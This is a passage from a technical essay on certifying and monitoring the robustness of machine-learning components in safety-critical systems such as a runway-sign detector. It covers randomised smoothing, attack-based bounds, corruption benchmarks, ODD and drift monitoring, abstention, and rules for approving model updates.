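The certificates from a test cover only the neighbourhoods of the test images. A new image has no certified radius until the system calculates one, which requires running the network on hundreds of noisy copies of that image. At ten images a second and 688 copies of each, the sign detector would have to run its network 6,880 times a second. If the developer installs the original network without the noise and the vote, the certificates don't apply to it.

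Recent work tries to make certification faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 86% at a radius of 0.5 and 81% at a radius of 3 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 70% and 29%. These radii limit the sum of the absolute changes, so they can't be compared with the 0.58 above. The method is faster because it replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation. The certified accuracies depend on that approximation, so an assessor shouldn't treat them as the same kind of guarantee without a bound on its error.

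### Attacks give an upper limit

An attack-based test searches for the most damaging change to each test input. Schweighofer and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

where *L* measures how wrong the network's output is, *y* is the correct answer and ε is the largest permitted change, often 8/255 of the range of each pixel value. For a large network, no practical algorithm is certain to find the maximum. If an attack succeeds, it proves that the network can fail on that input, but if it doesn't, a better attack might.

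Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. One attack makes it mislabel 150 of these, and a second makes it mislabel another 180, which leaves 620. The share of test images on which the network stays correct under every permitted change is therefore at most 62%, and further attacks can only lower this bound. If a certificate for the same network and the same permitted changes covers 45% of the images, the true share lies between 45% and 62%.

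*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares robustness to tested attacks with certified accuracy for software that detects intrusions into computer networks. Robustness to the attacks was higher in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this to a cautious certificate based on only 200 noisy copies. But the researchers designed their attacks against a different model and then transferred them, which often makes attacks weaker. They also measured robustness to the attacks only on inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand. The attacks limited the change to each feature, while the certificate limits the combined change, so the two figures aren't bounds on the same quantity.

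The history of defences is another reason for caution. Cullen and colleagues describe how developers learned to resist single-step attacks, and attackers then developed multi-step versions. Developers next tried defensive distillation, which later attacks also defeated. A defence can also make the attacker's search harder without removing the inputs on which the network fails.

An assessor should ask whether the testers designed their attacks for this system and its defences. Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to identify how an attacker could reach the system, assess possible defences, and test with current attack algorithms. For a runway-sign detector, putting a sticker on a sign would be much easier than altering pixels inside the aircraft's computer, so a pixel attack alone would test the wrong threat.

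### How often random changes cause failure

Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes after which a system still gives the correct answer. *PRBench* (2025) contrasts it with adversarial robustness, which depends on whether even one harmful change exists. Testers can estimate probabilistic robustness with the same statistics as any other failure rate. If 10,000 random changes to an image cause no failures, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all such changes would cause one.

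That image may still be easy to attack. Suppose it has 150,528 pixel values and lies at a distance of 0.5 from a flat boundary, beyond which the network gives a wrong answer. An attacker can cause an error with a change only slightly larger than 0.5, made straight towards the boundary. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 in every value typically has a total size of about 48, nearly 100 times as large, but almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary. The noise causes an error only if its component towards the boundary exceeds 0.5, which is four standard deviations and happens about once in 32,000 tries. A test with 10,000 random changes would find no failure 73% of the time.

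A result like this is useful if the random changes resemble something real, such as electrical noise in a camera. The claim has to include the distribution of the changes, because "99.9% of small changes" is meaningless without knowing which changes are likely. Testers should also apply the changes to many different signs, because results from one sign are as closely related as images from one encounter.

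It is less clear whether training against attacks also protects against random changes. *PRBench* calls the reported benefits anecdotal and notes that earlier studies' evaluation methods weren't comparable. It introduces a common benchmark that measures both kinds of robustness for each training method.

### Artificial fog, blur and broken pixels

Corruption benchmarks apply changes such as blur, noise, fog and image compression to ordinary test images. A widely used one, ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. For each type, testers add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide the sum by the same sum for an older reference network. The final score is the average of the 15 ratios, so it is a comparison with the reference network rather than an error rate.

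Newer studies often use plain averages. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, reports each model's average performance on medical images with changed contrast, noise, blur, compression and other corruptions. An average of this kind can hide one bad type, as two invented sign detectors show:

| Corruption | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
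|---|---|---|
| Noise | 95% | 86% |
| Motion blur | 94% | 85% |
| Low contrast | 95% | 86% |
| Compression | 96% | 87% |
| Lost columns of pixels | 95% | 85% |
| Fog | 41% | 81% |
| Average | 86% | 85% |

Detector A has the better average but misses more than half of the signs in fog. Failing completely on one of 15 corruption types lowers a plain average by less than seven points. The average also weights each type equally, regardless of how often it occurs. Compression errors may never occur on an aircraft whose camera sends uncompressed images, while fog may be common at its home airport.

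Artificial fog differs from real fog. A program may lower the contrast of an image evenly, while real fog can put droplets on the lens and halos around lamps. A corruption test can show that a detector is weak, but testers need to confirm a good result with images taken in real weather before using it to support a claim about weather.

*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a more specific procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. It begins with a requirement that sets the intensity of a disturbance and the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour. The engineer applies the disturbance to the test data, measures how the model behaves, and compares this with its behaviour on the undisturbed data. The tools include disturbances that imitate physical effects, such as blur from a vibrating camera and missing pixels,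 lines or columns from a damaged sensor.

If the model narrowly fails, the engineer can reduce the intensity of the perturbation until the change in performance is within the tolerance. Suppose a detector has 97% recall on clear images, and the requirement allows a loss of one percentage point under a three-pixel blur. Recall falls to 95.2%, so the detector fails. At two pixels, recall is 96.3%, which is within the tolerance. The engineer now knows how much blur the detector tolerates, but the detector still hasn't met the original requirement.

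The comparison with undisturbed data creates another loophole, because a detector whose recall falls from 60% to 59.5% would also pass. The requirement therefore needs to set a minimum recall as well as a maximum drop. Awadid and Robert report that industrial partners applied the method to weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection. The results are confidential, so outsiders can assess the procedure but not how well it predicted failures in operation.

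### Robustness of one kind may not extend to another

A model that resists attacks may still cope poorly with new conditions. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) supports an earlier finding that adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, can weaken the model's performance after a distribution shift. It also cites studies in which such training reduced ordinary accuracy, made models less fair, or weakened them against simpler attacks.

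One plausible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a model to rely on features that small changes can't erase, and some of these features are shortcuts. If most no-entry signs in the training data stand on grass, a detector might rely on the large area of grass around the sign. An attacker who may change each pixel only slightly can't remove the grass, so the detector does well in the attack test, but it could do badly at an airport where the signs stand on concrete.

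A model's weakness against attacks doesn't prove that it is weak in bad weather. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* notes that a feature can be extremely sensitive to tiny deliberate changes yet reliable under other shifts, and therefore measures the two separately. Developers need to do the same in a safety case.

### Is robustness separate from performance?

The need for separate tests doesn't settle whether robustness needs its own limit. Pai thinks that it doesn't. On this view, a model that fails on disturbed or abnormal inputs shows that its developers described the operational design domain and the distribution of inputs incompletely. Pai compares this with conventional aviation software, where engineers treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. Developers should therefore include abnormal inputs in the domain and count all failures in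 a single rate, which Pai splits into two parts:

$$R_p(f) = R_p^{(r)}(f) + R_p^{(g)}(f)$$

The first part covers failures caused by a lack of robustness, and the second covers the remaining failures on new inputs. For the sign detector, the two parts could add up to at most 0.124 per image. If failures on abnormal images accounted for 0.02, ordinary failures could account for up to 0.104. Pai leaves measuring the first part to future work. The derivation of 0.124 assumes a working camera and no adversarial changes during image processing.

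Aviation guidance and international standards both distinguish robustness from ordinary performance. EASA treats stability as a separate property, while ISO/IEC standards tend to include it in robustness, as Belkacem and colleagues explain. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, had already listed robustness as a separate certification challenge. Testing robustness separately is practical because a representative test contains few abnormal inputs, so testers have to look for them deliberately.

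Schweighofer and colleagues, who describe TÜV Austria's scheme, define robustness as keeping a certain level of performance under deviations from the application domain. Pai wants the domain to include abnormal inputs, but Schweighofer and colleagues count only inputs outside the domain as tests of robustness. They assess unfamiliar inputs, attacks and distribution shifts separately. Developers must describe unusual scenarios, collect test data for each, and show that the system recognises such inputs and has a safe fallback. If the sign detector's domain includes snow, missing a sign in snow would be poor performance under this scheme but a robustness failure under EASA's guidance.

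The three approaches lead to different decisions about sensor faults, attacks and conditions that nobody foresaw.

Pai's approach works best for sensor faults, because engineers can estimate how often they occur. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens with a damaged camera, and the detector then misses 5% of signs. This adds 0.00005 to the miss rate per encounter, a quarter of the limit of 0.0002. A robustness score without a frequency couldn't show whether this is acceptable. But the single rate doesn't show that a damaged camera stays damaged until someone repairs it. Until then, the affected aircraft would miss 5% of signs on every flight, 250 times the limit. The developer therefore also needs a separate limit for damaged cameras, or a reliable way to detect the damage and switch the alert off.

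A single failure rate works badly for deliberate attacks. Suppose someone designs a sticker that hides a no-entry sign from the detector. If testers assume one sign in a million carries such a sticker, the failure rate hardly changes. But the attacker chooses how often to use the sticker, and has more reason to use it once it works, so no sample of past encounters can establish its future frequency. A worst-case requirement is more suitable. It should cover the changes an attacker could really make to a sign, and be accompanied by the analysis of access and defences that Schweighofer and colleagues demand.

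An unforeseen condition may show that the domain was incomplete, as Pai's approach implies, but developers often discover this only after a failure. The other approaches have a similar gap, since testers can't collect examples of conditions that nobody has thought of. A system that recognises unfamiliar inputs may help, but its developers can measure how reliably it does so only on scenarios they have chosen. It might recognise snow and smoke but not a new type of illuminated sign. A single rate can at least include an allowance for unforeseen conditions. In the earlier example, the Good–Turing estimate put the probability of meeting a new kind of condition at 0.00012, and a cautious developer could count all such encounters as failures.

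Pai's approach is therefore the better way to add up risks whose frequency can be estimated. Separate tests are still necessary, because testers have to measure the failure rate under each fault before they can weight it. Attacks need their own requirement even when the description of the domain is complete.

### From evidence to wording

The figures in the table come from the invented examples above. The wording in the middle column is as strong as the evidence allows.

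| Evidence | Permitted wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | "For every input in this region, this version of the network meets this condition, assuming exact arithmetic." | "The system is proven safe." |
| Randomised smoothing | "For 60% of the test images, the smoothed classifier is correct and no change smaller than 0.5 alters its answer, with 99.9% confidence for each image." | "Certified answers are correct." |
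| Attack-based test | "After these two attacks, the network was still correct on 62% of the test images, so its robustness on them is at most 62%." | "The system resists attacks." |
| Random changes | "Fewer than 0.03% of random changes of this type cause a failure on this image, with 95% confidence." | "No small change causes a failure." |
| Corruption benchmark | "Recall was between 41% and 96% under six artificial corruptions, and lowest in fog." | "The detector is robust, with an average recall of 86%." |
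| Confiance.ai procedure | "A blur of two pixels reduced recall on the test data from 97% to 96.3%; a blur of three pixels exceeded the tolerance." | "The detector tolerates camera vibration." |

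## Keeping a certified figure valid in use

To match the evidence, a certified figure must be stated with the conditions under which it holds. Once the system is in service, someone has to check that those conditions still apply. EASA's Concept Paper assigns part of this check to the system itself, which should monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified range and distribution and whether its outputs stay within their performance limits.

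### Monitoring the operational design domain

An ODD monitor compares sensor readings with the limits in the ODD and warns the operator, or switches the system off, when a reading lies outside them. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger et al., 2025) describes flight tests of such a monitor at the German Aerospace Center. The intended use is an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site. In the tests, a drone carried a downward-facing camera and a neural network that detects people. The ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera tilts of up to 10 degrees.

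The researchers used mannequins instead of people. The drone recorded 6,993 images on 12 flights, and the researchers labelled a random sample of 587 by hand.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Labelled images inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The size of the improvement depends on the flight plan. Six of the 12 flights deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres, so an operator who rarely leaves the ODD would gain much less. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. The monitor was also not connected to the autopilot, so the flights didn't test whether an aircraft would abandon a landing in time.

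On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of adhesive tape over the lens to blur the images. The planned altitude, speed and tilt were all within the limits, so only a check of the images could reveal the fault. A second monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and share of edges. Only the share of edges revealed the tape, as it was at most 0.01 on that flight and at least 0.1 in the comparison images. A monitor limited to the other three properties would probably have missed the tape, and a different fault might leave the edges unchanged.

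Some limits in an ODD are hard to monitor because no sensor measures them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) specifies an ODD that excludes fog and rain for a system that detects runways during landing. The image data contain no record of the weather, so the monitor checks only the aircraft's position and orientation. Adding artificial fog to an image does not change the position, so the monitor accepts the image. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images lay inside the ODD, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

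An input can pass every such check and still lead to an error. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that classifiers often misclassify some of their own training data, while Dario and colleagues note that a model can also be right about unfamiliar inputs. They therefore distinguish monitors that detect unfamiliar data from monitors that detect the model's errors by examining its internal values or outputs. They judge a monitor by how many dangerous images it rejects, how many it lets through and how many good images it rejects.

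*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features a landing model relies on are active. If they are inactive, the model can still give a confident answer without a proper basis, even when the image looks normal.

### Comparing incoming data with reference data

SafeML is a statistical method for detecting drift, a gradual or sudden change in the data that a system receives. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, describe how it works:

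1. During development, engineers store the cumulative distribution of each feature for each class. For every value *x*, this function gives the share of cases at or below *x*.
2. In service, the monitor collects a batch of inputs and calculates the same functions, using the classes that the model assigns.
3. It measures the distance between the stored and the new functions.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, the system carries on. If it is slightly above, the monitor collects more data, and if it is far above, a person may take over.

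One of several possible distances is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two functions:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{reference}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|$$

For example, if 30% of the reference images and 55% of the new ones have a brightness of at most 0.4, *D* is at least 0.25.

Farhad and colleagues chose a batch of 120 samples, or four seconds of driving in a simulator. For one classifier, the average distance from the training data was 0.083 for the cases it got wrong and 0.019 for those it got right. On German traffic signs, a suitable threshold completely separated right answers from wrong ones. But the network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so the researchers had excluded one type of sign to make it unfamiliar, and most of the errors then involved that type. The experiment shows that SafeML can recognise an unfamiliar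 kind of sign, but it is weak evidence about errors on familiar ones.

The inputs can change without affecting the error rate. For example, slightly brighter images from a new camera may push their distance from the test data over the threshold while the detector works as well as before. If a sign's meaning changes but its appearance doesn't, the distance stays the same even though the detector's answers are now wrong.

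SafeML can also overlook an important change in the inputs. Suppose the sign detector misses 10% of signs in fog and almost none elsewhere. If fog makes up 0.1% of encounters, the miss rate is 0.0001, half the limit of 0.0002. If fog rises to 1%, the miss rate becomes 0.001, five times the limit. This increase in fog moves the distribution of any image property by at most 0.009, but with 120 independent samples, *D* has to reach about 0.12 to be significant at the 5% level. Images from the same four seconds are far from independent, so the test would be even weaker.

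A more sensitive threshold produces more false alarms, and the rule for combining test results also affects how many there are. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) use SafeML in a simulated convoy of cars that falls back to simpler cruise control when a traffic sign image looks unfamiliar. They calculate a p-value for each of the three colour channels. Their formula rejects the image if any p-value is 0.01 or lower, but their explanation partly describes a rule that requires all three channels to deviate. If the channels were independent, the first rule would reject about 3% of normal images, and the second would reject one in a million.

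### Handing over when unsure

Some systems abstain, which means that they hand a case to a person or a backup when they are unsure. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system handles itself, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases:

$$c = \Pr(\text{system acts}), \qquad R = \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{system acts})$$

If the person or backup has an error rate of *h* on the remaining cases, the overall error rate is

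$$cR + (1-c)\,h$$

In this invented example, people make errors in 5% of the cases they receive:

| Out of 1,000 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the system handles | 900 | 100 |
| Errors by the system | 18 | 1 |
| Selective risk | 2% | 1% |
| Errors by people on the other cases | 5 | 45 |
| Total errors | 23 | 46 |

System B has half the selective risk but leads to twice as many errors. B would look better under a certificate that limited only selective risk, so the certificate also needs to set a minimum coverage. If a system handles 800 of 1,000 random test cases and gets 8 of them wrong, the tester can allow each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong and state with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 77% and selective risk is at most 2%.

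A strict limit on selective risk can leave few cases on which the system may act. Priye and colleagues tested a language model that selects software tools. They could certify an average of 79% of calls when the target precision among the calls the model acted on was 80%, but only 17% when the target was 90%.

They also examined what happens to such a certificate after a shift, using a data set of user requests that includes some outside the system's scope. The target precision was 0.90, but the unadjusted policy reached only 0.753 when out-of-scope requests made up 30% of the traffic. Reweighting with the exact shares raised precision to 0.935, but coverage was then 0.455, so the system handed over more than half of the requests. With estimated weights, coverage was higher, at 0.687, but precision was 0.867, below the target.

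In another experiment, the researchers kept the requests the same but turned some confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting can't correct this kind of shift. With a change of 5%, recalibrating on new labels gave a precision of 0.913 at a coverage of 0.517. With a change of 10%, the system could no longer certify any answers and abstained entirely. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic was too slow to give much protection. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a change of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. These shifts are artificial, but they show that a continuously running monitor can still miss a small rise in errors for a long time.

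### Finding the misses that nobody noticed

Developers can collect evidence from real use before anyone relies on a system. In shadow operation, the system receives live inputs and its outputs are recorded, but neither the crew nor the vehicle acts on them. This tests the system on its real operating distribution without exposing anyone to its errors. It doesn't show how people will behave once they see the alerts, such as whether pilots will look for signs less carefully. It is also less informative for a system that steers, because the camera records only the situations that human steering leads to.

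In both shadow operation and normal service, false alarms are much easier to find than misses. An alarm leaves a record that someone can check, but a missed sign looks the same in the log as an empty taxiway. An operator who checks only the alarms can calculate precision but not recall. Suppose a million images triggered no alarm and 100 of them show a sign that the network missed. Annotators would have to inspect about 10,000 random images to find one miss. If the airport has a map of its signs, the operator can use the aircraft's recorded position to list every encounter with a sign and check whether the detector confirmed it.

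Where there is no such list, a second source can help estimate recall. If pilots independently report 500 signs and the detector confirmed 490 of them, its estimated recall is 98%. The estimate will be too high if pilots tend to overlook the same signs as the detector.

Reports also arrive late. In medicine, a missed tumour may remain unknown until a diagnosis years later. If the miss rate doubles this month but only half of this month's misses have been reported so far, the latest figure will look unchanged. The operator should therefore wait until most reports have arrived, or correct recent figures for the usual delay.

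### How long it takes to notice a doubled miss rate

Suppose a detector has a certified miss rate of 1%, and the operator wants to know if it rises to 2%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 1%, and wants a 90% chance of noticing if it is 2%. For a batch of *n* independent, correctly labelled encounters, the operator needs an alarm threshold of *k* misses for which

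$$\Pr(X \ge k \mid 1\%) \le 0.05, \qquad \Pr(X \ge k \mid 2\%) \ge 0.90$$

where *X*, the number of misses, follows a binomial distribution. The smallest batch that meets both conditions has about 1,240 encounters, with an alarm at 19 or more misses. The expected number of misses is about 12 at the old rate and 25 at the new one.

If the operator labels only 5% of encounters, collecting 1,240 labels takes 24,800 encounters. At the doubled miss rate, the detector misses about 496 signs in that time, 248 more than at the certified rate. Noticing the change takes longer if labels arrive late or if the change happens halfway through a batch, because the earlier encounters then dilute the result.

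A 5% chance of a false alarm per batch also means that an operator who checks one batch after another would get a false alarm about every 20 batches. Reducing this to one in 1,000 while keeping the 90% chance of detection takes about 2,600 encounters per batch. Operators can shorten the average delay with a running total updated after every encounter, such as a CUSUM chart from industrial quality control, but faster detection still brings more false alarms.

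For rarer failures, the delay becomes impractically long. With the original error rates, it takes about 62,000 labelled encounters, or 31,000 flights, to detect that the sign detector's miss rate has doubled from 0.0002 to 0.0004. Monitoring can catch a large failure much sooner. If the detector suddenly missed half of all signs, ten encounters would usually be enough to raise suspicion.

### Changing the model after approval

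A certified figure applies only to the version that was tested. Retraining can correct some errors and introduce others, so the new version may fail in different situations even if its average performance is the same. Developers should also treat a new camera, a different alarm threshold or a change in how the system votes across images as a new version. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) adds that a retrained network is likely to be right on a different set of inputs, so the best monitor will probably differ.

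An updated system doesn't always need a full new test. The new version's miss rate can't exceed the old version's by more than the share of encounters on which their results differ. Suppose the upper bound on the old sign detector's miss rate is 0.0001 and the limit is 0.0002. If both versions give the same result in 29,956 random encounters with signs, the developer can be 95% confident that they differ in fewer than 0.0001 of all encounters. The new version then meets the limit with at least 90% confidence, since each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. Nobody has to judge which results are correct, but the old bound must still apply to current conditions. The method suits small changes, such as a conversion to new hardware. A retrained network will usually differ from the old one too often and then needs a new test on fresh cases.

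The FDA lets manufacturers release some updates without a new application if the updates follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the original application. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For a tumour detector, a plan might allow retraining for a new scanner if recall on fresh scans is at least 92%. Extending the detector from adults to children would fall outside such a plan and would normally need a new application.

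The acceptance criterion should include a fixed minimum. If a plan only limited the loss of recall from each update to one percentage point, ten updates could lower recall from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule.

In aviation, the approval holder must classify each design change as minor or major. A change with an appreciable effect on reliability is major and generally needs EASA's approval. Issue 02 of the Concept Paper covers models that developers freeze before approval, so retraining a model changes the approved design. Models that keep learning in flight are outside its scope.

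Article 43 of the AI Act has a rule similar to the FDA's. Changes that a provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new assessment, even if the system keeps learning in service. But EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to Articles 8 to 15, not Article 43, so a developer of a runway-sign detector can't assume that an FDA-style plan would let it avoid a new approval.
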